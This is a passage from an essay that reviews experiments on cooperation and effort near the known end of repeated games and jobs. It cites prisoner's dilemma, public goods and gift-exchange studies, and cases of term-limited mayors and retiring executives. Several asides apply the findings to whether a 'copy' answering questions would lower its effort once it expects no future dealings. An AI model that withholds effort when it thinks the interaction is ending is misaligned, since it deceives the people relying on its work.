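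Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 94 subjects play up to 400 ten-round games online over twenty consecutive weekdays. The first defection came earlier in the game over several days, then its timing settled after about a week. About 40 percent of the players were what they call resilient cooperators, who did not defect first even when cooperating cost them a significant amount of money. A learning model suggested that a large enough minority of such people can permanently stop cooperation from unravelling, even if everyone else plays only for profit.

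Last-round cooperation in other experiments is close to zero, but such a low rate can hide many people who would have cooperated to the end with a willing partner. If 40 percent of players are resilient cooperators, who refuse to defect first, and partners meet at random, only 16 percent of pairs consist of two of them. In most other pairs that include a resilient cooperator, the partner defects before the end and the cooperator responds in kind, so she counts as a defector in the last round. This matters for the copy because the person who asked the question can't defect on it halfway through the answer.

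### One very long game, and games without rounds

In the experiments described so far, people learned about endings by going through many of them. In a British experiment, pairs played one continuous game of 300 rounds, and cooperation did not decline until the last few. This is consistent with the other results, since these players had no earlier endings to learn from. It also shows that people don't stop cooperating just because they have been playing for a long time. Most working relationships and friendships are more like this one long game than like a series of thirty short ones.

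Practice had the opposite of its usual effect when partners could react to each other almost at once. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, let subjects at the University of Bologna switch between cooperating and defecting about six times a second. Both players earned 1 point for each second of mutual cooperation and nothing for mutual defection. When only one cooperated, the defector gained 2 points a second and the cooperator lost 2. Subjects played 23 games, each with a different partner. Some knew that every game would last exactly 60 seconds, and others knew that every game would last exactly 20.

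An end-game effect remained, but it shrank with experience. In the first six 60-second games, pairs that had been cooperating stopped an average of 17.7 seconds before the end. In the last five, they stopped 7.1 seconds before it. In the 20-second games, the average fell from 7.4 seconds to 3.8.

Players could earn more by waiting to defect. Suppose Ben would cooperate to the end unless Ann defects, and that he takes *k* seconds to react. If she defects with *x* seconds left, she gets 2 points a second until he reacts and nothing afterwards, instead of 1 point a second for *x* seconds. She gains only if *x* is less than 2*k*. In games that began with one player cooperating and the other defecting, Bigoni and colleagues found that the cooperator typically took about one and a half seconds to defect as well. By that measure, defecting earned a player more points only in the last three seconds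 or so, and beginners stopped cooperating far too early.

### Paying into a common fund

In a public goods game, several people decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits all of them. In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2025) put 180 students into fixed groups of four and gave each student five tokens a round. Students earned a dollar for each token they kept. Each token they contributed earned every group member, including the contributor, 50 cents, so it cost the contributor a net 50 cents and brought the group two dollars. Selfish players who know the number of rounds should contribute nothing, by the same backward induction as before.

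Some groups knew they would play six rounds, and others knew they would play eleven. For the rest, the experimenters rolled a die after each round and stopped the game if it showed a six, which gave an average of about six rounds. The table shows how many of the five tokens the average student contributed.

| Round | Known end after six | Known end after eleven | Ended by die |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.60 |
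| **5** | 1.95 | 2.23 | 1.83 |
| **6** | 1.08 | 2.07 | 2.20 |
| **9** | – | 1.42 | 2.44 |
| **11** | – | 0.48 | 2.67 |

Only three of the groups whose game length depended on a die roll were still playing in round eleven, but Anderson and colleagues confirmed that the groups that lasted longest had not been more generous at the start.

Economists have long argued over why contributions fall. People may be learning that they earn more by keeping their tokens, or they may have known this all along and contributed only to encourage the others. In round six, students in the six-round game gave about half as much as students in the eleven-round game. Both sets of students had equal experience by then, so learning can't explain the gap. Learning may explain some of the slow decline in earlier rounds, and so may discouragement, since students in both games gave less after the others in their group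 had given less. Even allowing for this, contributions fell sharply as the known end approached.

In 1988, James Andreoni tried another way of separating learning from strategy. After a ten-round game, he surprised his subjects by announcing that they would play again. Contributions jumped, most of all in groups that had stayed together, whereas people who had learned that contributing doesn't pay should have kept giving little. This restart effect suggests that the subjects had been responding to the approaching end of the game. But strategy doesn't explain everything, because subjects whose groups changed every round had given more than those in fixed groups, even though they had less chance to influence others' later choices.

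Some contributions may be mistakes. Burton-Chellew and others, cited by Embrey and colleagues, compared how people play against other people and against computers. They concluded that misunderstanding how to earn the most money explains much of the behaviour that researchers had attributed to concern for others.

### Random, unknown and private endings

Hiding the last round should raise cooperation if knowing it causes the drop, but experiments have produced mixed results. Dal Bó found more cooperation with a random end than with a known one, in the first round as well as the last. Normann and Wallace (2012) compared known, unknown and random endings and found no significant difference in average cooperation. Bigoni and colleagues found the reverse of Dal Bó's result in 20-second games, where subjects cooperated 63.3 percent of the time with a known end and 52.3 percent with a random one.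 In 60-second games, the rates were nearly equal.

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging contributions over whole games. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment by Tan and Wei in which groups played either a known ten rounds or a random number that averaged ten. Average contributions did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but contributions fell steeply towards the end only when the end was known. A drop in the last two rounds affects half of a four-round game but only a fifth of a ten-round game, so the average over a longer game can easily hide it.

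Practice probably matters too. Dal Bó's subjects played many short games, while Normann and Wallace's played one long game whose ending rules took effect only after 22 rounds. Anderson and colleagues cite a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette, which concluded that random endings generally increase cooperation, and more so as people gain experience. But practice can't be essential, because Anderson and colleagues found that students who played only once contributed more when the end was random.

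A random ending can also keep players from learning to cooperate. If a game stops after a few seconds, a player who defected at the start comes out ahead and never sees what cooperation would have earned. Bigoni and colleagues think this is why their subjects were slow to cooperate in short games with random endings. To test the idea, they gave other subjects games of the same varying lengths but announced each length in advance. Both the variation and the unpredictability slowed the growth of cooperation, and unpredictability had the larger effect. Mengel and others reanalysed earlier experiments with slower games and found that there, too, people who had played longer games tended to cooperate more in later ones.

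A game can have a fixed last round without the players having common knowledge of it. In one experiment, one player in each pair was told the true number of rounds and the other was told that number minus five, and neither knew which they had. A player who saw the number ten knew that the game would last either ten or fifteen rounds. Many players kept cooperating past the round they had been given. This is consistent with theory, because cooperating until the second-last round is an equilibrium under these conditions.

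Some people choose not to find out which round will be the last. Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, told 384 subjects that a game would last between 7 and 17 rounds and offered to tell them the exact number. About 22 percent declined. Cooperation fell from 33 percent in the second-last round to 30 percent in the last when neither player knew the number, and from 38 percent to 14 percent when both did.

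Pairs who didn't know when the game would end started out more cooperative than informed pairs but cooperated less after round four, perhaps because each player feared that the other would defect first. The later difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in total earnings. There were few uninformed pairs, and people who would rather not know when a game ends may be more trusting anyway, so the experiment can't show that ignorance itself made them cooperate.

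In some pairs, only one player knew how long the game would last, and that player was significantly more likely than the uninformed partner to defect in the last round. An operator who doesn't tell a copy which question is its last puts it in a similar position to the uninformed partner, with less reason to stop making an effort.

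## How much cooperation depends on expecting a future

If Ann cooperates with Ben for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, she may have cooperated only to keep him cooperating, or she may have defected only because she expected him to defect. Comparing people who keep one partner with people who change partners every round doesn't separate these explanations, because someone who willingly returns cooperation may also cooperate less with changing partners if she expects less cooperation from them.

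The lack of a future might give the copy a reason to be careless, but fear that the asker will defect does not, because the asker has already acted.

### Choosing for both cases

Reuben and Suetens ran their experiment at Tilburg University in 2007. Mutual cooperation gave each player 22 points and mutual defection gave each 15. A player who defected on a cooperator got 33, and the cooperator got 10. The continuation probability was 0.60, just below the threshold derived earlier, which is 11/18 (about 0.61) for these payoffs, so players who knew each other to be selfish could not sustain cooperation.

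First movers chose one action for the case with another round and one for the case without. For each case, second movers planned a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. Players learned whether the game was over and what the other player had done only after making these choices.

Each of the 180 subjects played one game. Sixty of them, in 30 pairs, used this full method, and the others served as controls. Among the 30 pairs, 48 percent of choices were cooperative when the game continued and 15 percent when it ended. Second movers chose the following strategies.

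| Strategy | What the second mover does | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional defection** | Always defects | 44% |
| **Reputation building** | Returns cooperation only if the game continues | 33% |
| **Strong reciprocity** | Returns cooperation in every round | 6% |
| **Unconditional cooperation** | Always cooperates | 5% |
| **Other** | Various combinations | 13% |

When the first mover cooperated, 48 percent of second movers cooperated if the game continued and 21 percent if it ended. About a third of those who cooperated at the end would have defected on a cooperator if the game had continued. Neither selfishness nor reciprocity explains this pattern, and some of these subjects may have been confused. The other two-thirds, 14 percent of all second movers, cooperated in both cases. So about three in ten of those who would repay cooperation while the game continued would also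 do so at the end.

### Who caused the drop

Reuben and Suetens divide the end-game effect, a drop of 32.9 percentage points, into three parts. They attribute 18.6 points to first movers who expected to meet defection and 13.6 to second movers who had cooperated for strategic reasons. The remaining 0.8 came from second movers responding to the extra defections by first movers.

First movers' cooperation fell from 56 to 19 percent. Since they were half of the players, this drop of 37 percentage points lowered overall cooperation by about half as much. The researchers attributed all of the first movers' drop to expectations, because second movers rarely cooperated with a defector. A first mover therefore had little hope of earning 33 points by defecting, and would defect mainly to avoid ending up with 10.

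This fear was justified. A first mover who is sure that the second mover will answer defection with defection expects 15 points from defecting. Cooperating earns him more on average only if the second mover is at least 42 percent likely to cooperate in return, and only 21 percent of second movers would have done so. So the largest part of the drop was mostly an indirect result of the second movers' strategic motives. If all cooperation had been strategic and first movers had foreseen this, first and second movers would each have caused half of the drop, which is close to what happened.

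The exact split also depends on which players were paired. Averaged over all possible pairings, the drop is 30.1 points. First movers' expectations account for 18.6 of those points, second movers' strategic motives for 8.9, and second movers' responses to defection for 2.6. The relevant figure for the copy is the second movers' fall from 48 to 21 percent.

### Few subjects and a tempting payoff

With only 30 second movers, sampling error alone could put the true last-round rate anywhere from about 10 to 38 percent. The control groups provide a partial check. In one, players knew before choosing whether the round was the last, and cooperation fell from 39 to 25 percent. In another, second movers also saw the first mover's choice before replying, and cooperation fell from 42 to 20 percent. These drops were smaller, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

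In the last round, a second mover who defected after the first mover cooperated gained 11 points (€1.65) and cost the first mover 12 points (€1.80). To cooperate purely out of concern for him, she would have had to value his points at least eleven twelfths as much as her own.

The players also had almost no shared past. The average game lasted 2.73 rounds, and each game had a 40 percent chance of ending after the first round. The experiment therefore can't show how people treat a partner who has been good to them for years.

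Reuben and Suetens (2018), in *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, provide some evidence on whether kindness depends on how much a player must give up. They had 142 students at Northwestern University play one round of a game, with a one-half chance of a second and final round. In one version, a second mover who defected on a cooperator gained 13 points while he lost 28, so she would prefer to cooperate if she valued his points at more than 0.46 of her own. In the other, she gained 20 and he lost 21, which raised that threshold to 0.95.

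In the last five of sixteen games, 19 percent of second movers in each version returned cooperation in the final round, and 14 percent returned it in both rounds. If second movers had weighed their partner's loss against their own gain, they should have cooperated much more often in the version where cooperating cost them less. Those who cooperated seem to have been following a rule that did not depend much on the price.

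### Strategic cooperation that could not pay

Reuben and Suetens chose the payoffs in this later experiment so that nobody could gain by building a reputation. In the version with the higher reward for mutual cooperation, a second mover who returned cooperation got 37 points and, at best, a half chance of another round in which she could defect on a cooperator for 50. That averages 62 points. If she defected at once, she got 50 points and a half chance of 25 more, an average of 62.5. In the other version, mutual cooperation paid only 30 points, so returning cooperation averaged at most 55 points, compared with 62.5 for defecting at once.

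Even so, experienced second movers planned to return cooperation at first and defect afterwards 19 percent of the time in the version with the higher reward and 6 percent in the other. This fits Cabral and colleagues' suggestion that people bring habits from lasting relationships into the laboratory. The mistake cost little, particularly because first movers rarely cooperated, so most of these plans were never carried out. But the researchers found that the low cost could not fully explain how often people made it.

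Some of the cooperation that looks strategic may therefore involve no calculation. This offers little reassurance about the copy, because people with this habit still stopped cooperating in the final round. They had apparently learned to return favours only while more dealings lay ahead, so an unthinking habit can depend on expecting a future, just as a calculated plan can.

### Whether generous people cooperate more

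In the last round at Tilburg, 21 percent of second movers cooperated when the first mover had cooperated. That is close to the share of unselfish subjects in the veto game of Cabral and colleagues, about 23 percent. The match may be a coincidence, because the first figure measures a single kind of choice, while the second measures a motive inferred from many choices.

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, measured generosity separately. In their experiment, 278 subjects in the Boston area played prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 7/8. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. The computer reversed one choice in eight at random, so a defection could be an accident. Afterwards each subject played a dictator game, dividing $6 between themselves and a stranger who had no say. Forty-five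 percent gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

In the sessions where cooperating gave the partner only 3 units, constant defection was the only equilibrium for selfish players. In those sessions, people who gave money away cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more often than people who gave nothing. In the other sessions, where cooperation could be profitable, the estimated difference was 4 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Selfish people in those sessions were, if anything, less likely to defect all the time, presumably because they saw that cooperating was profitable.

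Most subjects also rated earning the most points in the long run as a stronger reason for cooperating than helping the other player, doing the right thing or not upsetting anyone. Dreber and colleagues conclude that generosity is not a major source of cooperation in repeated games. The exception is more relevant to the copy, which also has nothing to gain by cooperating. But only 72 subjects played in those sessions, and the difference between them and the others became statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for characteristics such as age, gender and field of study.

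Good will played a much bigger role in a larger experiment. Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, had 1,074 students in Cologne and Bonn first play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each student was asked how they would respond to a first mover who cooperated and to one who defected. Forty-four percent chose to return cooperation, although defecting would have earned them €25 rather than €15. Only 7 percent chose to cooperate with a defector.

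The researchers called the 44 percent prosocial and the rest selfish, then sorted the students into groups for twenty repeated games. In the main experiment, each round had a 0.6 probability of being followed by another, which was too low for selfish players to sustain cooperation. The table shows the share who cooperated in the first round of a game.

| | Prosocial groups | Mixed groups | Selfish groups |
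|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability 0.6, students knew how the groups were made up** | 72% | 35% | 18% |
| **Probability 0.6, students did not know** | 68% | 46% | 22% |
| **Probability 0.8, students knew** | 85% | 67% | 40% |

These results may help explain why Dreber and colleagues found so little. In a mixed group, prosocial and selfish people can behave much alike, because a prosocial person who meets selfish partners soon stops cooperating, and a selfish person who expects prosocial partners may cooperate for profit. When prosocial students played only with each other, they continued to cooperate more than selfish groups did. In a version with forty games, they cooperated 61 percent of the time in the second half, compared with 22 percent in selfish groups.

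Hugh's copies all share his character, so they would form either a prosocial group or a selfish one. But in the repeated games in Cologne and Bonn, another round was always possible, so the table doesn't show how such a group would behave when everyone knows the current round is the last. The one-shot figure of 44 percent is more relevant to that situation.

The German students' cooperation rate in the one-shot game is about twice the last-round rate at Tilburg. Defecting was somewhat less tempting for the German students, because it gained them €10 and lost their partner €15. Results from Northwestern suggest that this may not explain much of the gap. Differences between the groups of students, or between a one-shot game and a last round, could also matter. Prosocial and selfish students did equally well on an intelligence test, so the cooperation probably wasn't due to slower students failing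 to see that they would earn more by defecting.

Kölle and colleagues also tested whether students would follow a rule that helped nobody. Each student had 50 balls to divide between a blue urn, which paid 2 cents a ball, and a yellow urn, which paid 4 cents. The instructions said that the rule was to use the blue urn, but there was no penalty for ignoring it. Prosocial students put an average of 23.2 balls in the blue urn, and selfish students put in 15.3. People may return cooperation partly because they are generally willing to do what is expected of them. Someone like that might answer a question carefully just because that was the task.

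### A partner nobody can help

Some cooperation in these games might be a mistake rather than kindness. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) removed kindness as a motive by having people play 24 repeated games against a computer program. The subjects knew that the program played grim trigger, meaning it would stop cooperating for good after a single defection. The threshold continuation probability was 0.5, as in Ann and Ben's game.

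When the probability of another round was 0.1, 9.5 percent of first-round choices were cooperative, and when it was 0.7, 76 percent were. A future reward can therefore greatly increase cooperation even when neither side cares about the other. But people were far from perfect calculators. They cooperated in 48 percent of first rounds but should have done so in only 33 percent, and 52 percent of them went back to cooperating at least once after defecting, even though this could not make the program cooperate again.

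Dal Bó's subjects cooperated with human strangers in one-shot games at about the same rate as the 9.5 percent, so cooperation at that level is weak evidence of kindness. But mistakes can't account for most of the 44 percent in the German experiment. Someone choosing carelessly should cooperate with a defector about as often as with a cooperator, and only 7 percent cooperated with a defector. In the last round at Tilburg, 21 percent cooperated with a cooperator and 6 percent with a defector.

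Subjects also cooperated less as a game went on, although the chance of another round never changed. Duffy and colleagues suspect the subjects were trying to guess the last round and defect in it. Subjects who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers did this more often. Not telling a copy when the end will come may therefore not fully protect its last answers, because a clever copy may start guessing.

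### When defecting gains almost nothing

A careful answer might take the copy very little effort, whereas most of these games offered a substantial reward for defecting. *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Chakraborty, 2023) varied that reward within a game. Ninety students at the University of British Columbia played eight games of five rounds. Each round's payoffs were three quarters of the previous round's for some students and one quarter for others. In the last round, a student who defected on a cooperator gained about 63 Canadian cents in the first group and less than one cent in the second.

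Fewer students cooperated in the first round when payoffs shrank fast (27 percent) than when they shrank slowly (41 percent), because they had less to gain from later rounds. In the last round, more students cooperated in the fast-shrinking game (23 percent) than in the slow one (12 percent). Their choices were too consistent to be random, even with so little money involved. In the fast-shrinking game, 93 percent of those who had reached mutual cooperation in round four cooperated again in round five.

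From the students' choices, Chakraborty estimated that 40 to 49 percent were selfish, 6 to 20 percent were altruists, who value the partner's earnings, and 36 to 45 percent valued mutual cooperation itself at roughly one dollar. Someone in the last group would give up mutual cooperation for two dollars but not for a cent, even in the last round. This suggests that when few people cooperate in the last round of an ordinary game, many of the defectors might have cooperated if it had cost them less.

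By the model's estimate, at most 4 percent of participants cooperated out of a duty that did not depend on the partner. In the last two rounds of the fast-shrinking game, students cooperated 61 percent of the time if their partner had just cooperated and 12 percent if the partner had just defected. If a copy behaves like these students, it may well put a little effort into a last answer for someone who has treated it decently, but do so much less often for someone who hasn't.

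## Effort at the end of a job

An employer can see whether someone came to work but often can't prove how carefully they worked. Courts can't enforce careful work without that proof, so a selfish employee needs another reason to work carefully. She may fear dismissal, or hope that a satisfied employer will renew her contract or raise her pay. She may also care about her reputation with other employers, who can ask for a reference. On her last day, she has no dismissal to fear and no renewal to hope for, but a good reference is still useful to her unless she is retiring.

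### A job with an end date

Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz modelled the fear of dismissal in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984). Firms pay workers more than they could expect to get after losing the job, and dismiss anyone they catch slacking. Jobs in the model have no fixed end, so a worker always has the same amount to lose and works equally hard throughout. In 2015, Chen and Zoega studied a version with a finite horizon, in which effort falls as the job nears its end.

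Suppose Ann works for Ben, who pays her €100 a week more than she could get elsewhere. Careful work is tedious, and she would give up €60 a week to avoid it. If she slacks, there is a one in four chance that Ben notices that week and dismisses her. If he does, she keeps that week's pay but loses the extra €100 for every week that remains.

| Weeks left after this one | Expected loss from slacking this week | What Ann does |
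|---|---|---|
| **0** | €0 | Slacks |
| **1** | €25 | Slacks |
| **2** | €44 | Slacks |
| **3** | €58 | Slacks |
| **4** | €68 | Works carefully |

With one week left after the current one, slacking gives her a one in four chance of losing €100, an expected loss of €25. With two weeks left, those weeks are worth €175 to her, not €200, because she expects to slack next week and may lose the last week's pay. She works carefully only when the expected loss is more than €60, so she slacks for the last four weeks. If Ben always noticed, she would slack only in the last week. If other jobs paid €20 a week more, dismissal would cost her less and she would start slacking a week sooner.

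Ben has no selfish reason to keep paying the extra €100 in weeks when he expects her to slack. If he can change her pay from week to week, he will cut it for the last four weeks. She then has no future extra pay to lose by slacking in the week before the cut, so she slacks that week too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the first, as it does to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A contract or pay scale that fixes her pay in advance prevents this.

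A reference can keep Ann careful until the end. Suppose Ben will tell her next employer about any slacking he notices, and that this would cost her more than €240. If he has a one in four chance of noticing, her expected loss is more than the €60 she saves by slacking, even in her last week.

### Ten rounds with one firm

The gift-exchange game is a laboratory version of such a job. One player, the firm, offers a wage, which the other player, the worker, accepts or rejects. If the worker accepts, they choose how much effort to make. Effort costs the worker money, and the firm can't enforce it. In *Reputation or Reciprocity?*, Gächter and Falk (2001) had 116 students in Vienna play this game for ten rounds. Sixty faced a different partner in every round, and the other 56 kept the same partner throughout. Everyone knew which arrangement they were in and how many rounds there would be.

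The firm could offer a wage between 20 and 120 guilders, the currency of the experiment. It earned the difference between 120 and the wage, multiplied by the worker's effort. The worker earned the wage minus a fixed travel cost of 20 and the cost of the effort. The minimum effort of 0.1 cost nothing. Each further 0.1 cost 1 guilder up to 0.3, 2 guilders from 0.3 to 0.8, and 3 guilders from 0.8 to the maximum of 1.0, so the maximum effort cost 18 guilders in total.

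Suppose the firm pays 60. If the worker chooses an effort of 0.7, the firm earns 42 and the worker 30. If the worker chooses the minimum of 0.1, the firm earns 6 and the worker 40. So by choosing the minimum, the worker gains 10 guilders, about 36 euro cents, and the firm loses 36 guilders. A selfish worker always chooses the minimum, and a firm that expects this offers 21, just enough to get the worker to accept. The firm then earns 9.9 guilders and the worker earns 1.

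In the games with changing partners, workers chose an average effort of about 0.41, and firms earned 19.4 guilders a round, roughly twice the prediction for selfish players. Workers made more effort when the wage was higher, by about 0.07 for every extra 10 guilders. This pattern fits reciprocity better than simple good will towards the firm. An extra 0.1 of effort earns the firm 9 guilders at a wage of 30 but only 3 at a wage of 90, so someone who just wanted to help the firm would have more reason to work hard when it paid badly. However, a worker who disliked being much better off than the firm might also work harder at higher wages.

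Workers who kept the same partner responded more strongly to wages, with about 0.11 more effort for every extra 10 guilders. They worked harder than workers who changed partners in the second round and in rounds five to nine, but their effort fell sharply in the tenth and last round. Wages did not fall significantly between rounds nine and ten, so workers weren't just responding to worse pay. Boredom can't explain the drop either, because effort did not fall in the same way among workers who changed partners.

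Effort fell back to about the one-shot level, which was still above the minimum. In the last round, 25 of the 28 workers got a wage offer that gave them a real choice of effort. These workers' average effort was 0.40, calculated from the individual choices that Gächter and Falk list. That average describes hardly any of them, since eleven chose the minimum of 0.1, three chose between 0.2 and 0.4, and eleven chose 0.5 or more.

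### Reciprocators and imitators

Gächter and Falk used the last round to separate workers who were willing to return a favor from those who had only pretended to be. Of the 25 workers who kept the same partner, 17 had clearly raised and lowered their effort with their wage. Twelve of these, or 48 percent of the 25, still chose more than the minimum effort in the last round, and the researchers classed them as genuine reciprocators. The other five, or 20 percent, chose the minimum, and the researchers called them imitators. Among workers with changing partners, who had no reason to pretend, 53 percent were reciprocators. That is close to 48 percent, so the prospect of future rounds doesn't seem to have weakened people's willingness to return a favor.

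The count of imitators is probably too low. Six more workers chose the minimum effort in the last round, but Gächter and Falk classed them as plain egoists because their earlier effort had not followed the wage closely enough. Four of those six had worked above the minimum for all nine earlier rounds and, much like the imitators, stopped in the tenth, when they no longer had a selfish reason to do more. Gächter and Falk also used a second test, based only on whether effort usually moved in the same direction as the wage. By that test, 40 percent were imitators and 56 percent were reciprocators.

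By the second test, 14 of the 24 workers who had seemed to reciprocate still made some effort in the last round. In the prisoner's dilemma at Tilburg, only about three in ten of those who would repay cooperation during the game would also do so at the end. The tests aren't equally strict. A second mover at Tilburg had to cooperate fully or not at all, while a worker in Vienna could count as a reciprocator by choosing an effort of 0.2, which cost one guilder. A worker whose effort fell from 0.9 to 0.2 would still pass the Vienna test, but a reciprocator who responded to a low final wage with minimum effort would fail it.

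After the first ten rounds, some of the students played ten more, and those who had kept one partner got a new one. In these games, average effort rose from 0.47 in the first set to 0.52 in the second. Effort still dropped only in the last round, and the drop did not spread to earlier rounds the way it had among Selten and Stoecker's students. But the Viennese students had experienced only one ending before, so they had little chance to learn to stop sooner.

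Effort in the lasting pairs tended to rise until the drop. This is odd if workers were only building a reputation, because a reputation is worth less as the end approaches. Gächter and Falk suggest that the partners were extending trust gradually, with each good round encouraging a slightly more generous one. Something similar may happen in real jobs, where employers often give new employees small responsibilities first.

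### Firms that could keep good workers

In Vienna, a firm could not replace a worker who slacked. But Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, let firms and workers choose whom to deal with. The experiment had seven firms and ten workers, so three workers were always without a job. In each of 15 rounds, a firm could offer a contract to all workers or privately to one, and could rehire the same worker as long as both were willing. Firms punished low effort mainly by ending the relationship.

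In a second experiment, reported in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011) reversed the numbers, so that ten firms competed for seven workers and anyone who lost a job could easily find another. In both markets, other firms never learned how a worker had behaved, so workers had no wider reputation to protect. For comparison, the researchers ran versions in which everyone got a new identification number each round, so nobody could recognize a previous partner. Effort ran from 1 to 10 and cost the same as in Vienna.

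| | Average effort, partners can stay together | Average effort, partners can't recognize each other | Average wage, partners can stay together | Average wage, partners can't recognize each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More workers than firms** | 6.9 | 3.3 | 40.1 | 24.3 |
| **More firms than workers** | 6.7 | 4.9 | 54.2 | 41.6 |

Firms used renewal much as the theory predicts. In the markets where partners could stay together, workers who delivered the requested effort got another offer from their firm about 80 percent of the time. Workers accepted 98 percent of their current firm's offers when jobs were scarce but only 72 percent when workers were scarce, and they usually declined because another firm offered at least as much. Effort remained high when workers were scarce partly because wages were higher, and many workers responded to higher wages even when they had no prospect of working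 for the firm again.

In both markets where partners could stay together, effort rose slowly for about eleven rounds and then fell. For the same wage and the same kind of offer, workers made 0.4 points less effort in the last five rounds than in earlier rounds if jobs were scarce, and 0.8 points less if workers were scarce. These averages include rounds in which some effort was still worthwhile, so the drop in the last round was presumably larger. When partners couldn't recognize each other, effort was not significantly different in the last five rounds. The larger drop where workers were scarce fits the example of Ann and Ben, because workers lose less from dismissal when other jobs are easy to find.

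A draft of the second paper, Brown, Falk and Fehr's *Competition and Relational Contracts* (2004), describes the last round in the market where workers were scarce. Sixteen of the 35 workers made the minimum effort, eight chose between 2 and 5, and eleven chose 8 or more. All sixteen had received more than the minimum wage. They had exceeded the minimum effort in 73 percent of their earlier trades, and six had averaged an effort above 7.

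Forty-six percent of these workers chose the minimum in the last round, compared with 44 percent in Vienna. Each experiment had so few workers that the two figures may be close by chance. Still, both experiments suggest that the average end-game effect combines people who stop working as soon as they have nothing more to gain with people who carry on at a high level. An employer who has only seen them work under the threat of dismissal can't easily tell the two groups apart.

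### Notice periods and probation

Someone who has resigned but not yet left seems to be in the same position as a worker in the last round. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *How Costly Is Turnover?*, studied sales in small retail teams and found that productivity fell after a member gave notice but before they left. A drop in a team's sales doesn't show who sold less, and Kuhn and Yu attribute part of it to the colleagues who were staying. They had to spend some of their time recruiting a replacement, and the coming departure may also have lowered their morale.

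The departing employee's own drop in effort could therefore be much smaller than the team's loss, or larger if colleagues were making up for some of it. Even individual sales figures wouldn't show whether leaving reduces effort, because people who resign differ from people who stay. Boredom with the job, for example, may cause someone to sell less and later to resign. People who give notice also usually have another employer or will need one soon, so their reputation still matters, whereas a worker in the last round of an experiment no longer benefits from a good reputation.

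Andrea Ichino and Regina Riphahn studied job security in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* (2005). They followed 545 men and 313 women whom a large Italian bank hired for office jobs. The bank could dismiss them easily for the first twelve weeks, and afterwards the law protected them. Absences jumped once the protection began, particularly among men. Job security is a more likely cause than new employees learning how much absence their colleagues thought acceptable, or having less to prove as the bank got to know them, since those changes would more likely have raised absences gradually.

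Selection would be expected to reduce absence after probation, because the bank could dismiss its least reliable recruits before their protection began. Absence rose anyway, but that doesn't necessarily mean employees slacked more. They may have come to work ill during probation, and some of the later absences may have been for illnesses that should have kept them at home during probation too.

After probation, the bank could not dismiss employees as easily, but they could still expect to stay for years, with promotions to hope for and colleagues to get along with. The study therefore supports one step in the explanation of end-game effects, that people make less effort when dismissal is less of a threat. It does not show what people do when they are about to leave.

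### Mayors in their last term

Term limits provide a cleaner ending, because the law sets the date and the official knows it in advance. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), used audit reports from a federal program that chose municipalities by lottery. Mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27 percent fewer resources than mayors who could not.

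Second-term mayors differ from first-term mayors in more than being unable to run again. Voters have chosen them twice, which may mean that they are more able or more honest than average, or better at hiding corruption. They have also had four more years to find opportunities for corruption. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and made other comparisons that accounted for political experience. The difference in corruption remained, so losing the chance of re-election probably explains much of it.

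Declining ability is not a plausible explanation, because one term is a short time and stealing public money takes initiative. Declining interest is harder to rule out, since a mayor who no longer cared about the town might be less reluctant to steal from it. But the difference between first-term and second-term mayors was larger in towns where the courts were less likely to punish corruption, which suggests that incentives mattered. Where punishment was more likely, mayors in their last term still had to consider what the courts might do after they left office.

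Mayors in their last term still have some future to consider. They can seek another office, support a successor from their own party or go on living among the people they governed. The 27 percent therefore measures the effect of losing one important incentive while keeping several others, and the effect of losing them all might be larger. The figure is also an average, and like the average effort in the last round in Vienna, it may combine officials who changed completely with others who did not change at all.

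### Executives about to retire

A chief executive about to retire may have little reason to slack but a strong reason to prefer quick results. Spending on research reduces reported profit immediately, while the benefits may arrive years later. If her bonus depends on this year's profit, she gains by cutting research just before she leaves, and her successor loses the later benefits. Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan tested this in *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem* (1991), using companies that did a lot of research, and found that chief executives spent less on research and development in their final years in office.

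Companies in trouble often cut research and replace their chief executive at about the same time, so the spending might fall without any change in incentives. Dechow and Sloan found no evidence that poor performance explained the cuts. They also found no similar cuts in investments such as buildings and machinery, whose cost accountants spread over many years. Both kinds of spending would probably have fallen if an ageing executive had lost interest in the company's future or the company had run out of good projects. The cuts were smaller when the executive owned more of the company's shares, whose price can reflect the value of research that has not yet produced a profit.

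Later evidence gives this idea less support. Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman, in *Financial Performance Surrounding CEO Turnover* (1993), examined research, advertising, investment and accounting decisions together and concluded that poor performance explained most of the changes around a chief executive's departure. Executives seemed to use their discretion only in companies that had already been doing badly. Retiring executives do face the temptation, but it is unclear how many give in to it.

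These results also concern misconduct other than slacking. The executive may work as hard as ever in her last year but choose the projects that look best before she leaves. An employer who measured only hours or effort would miss this.

### Sellers who are about to disappear

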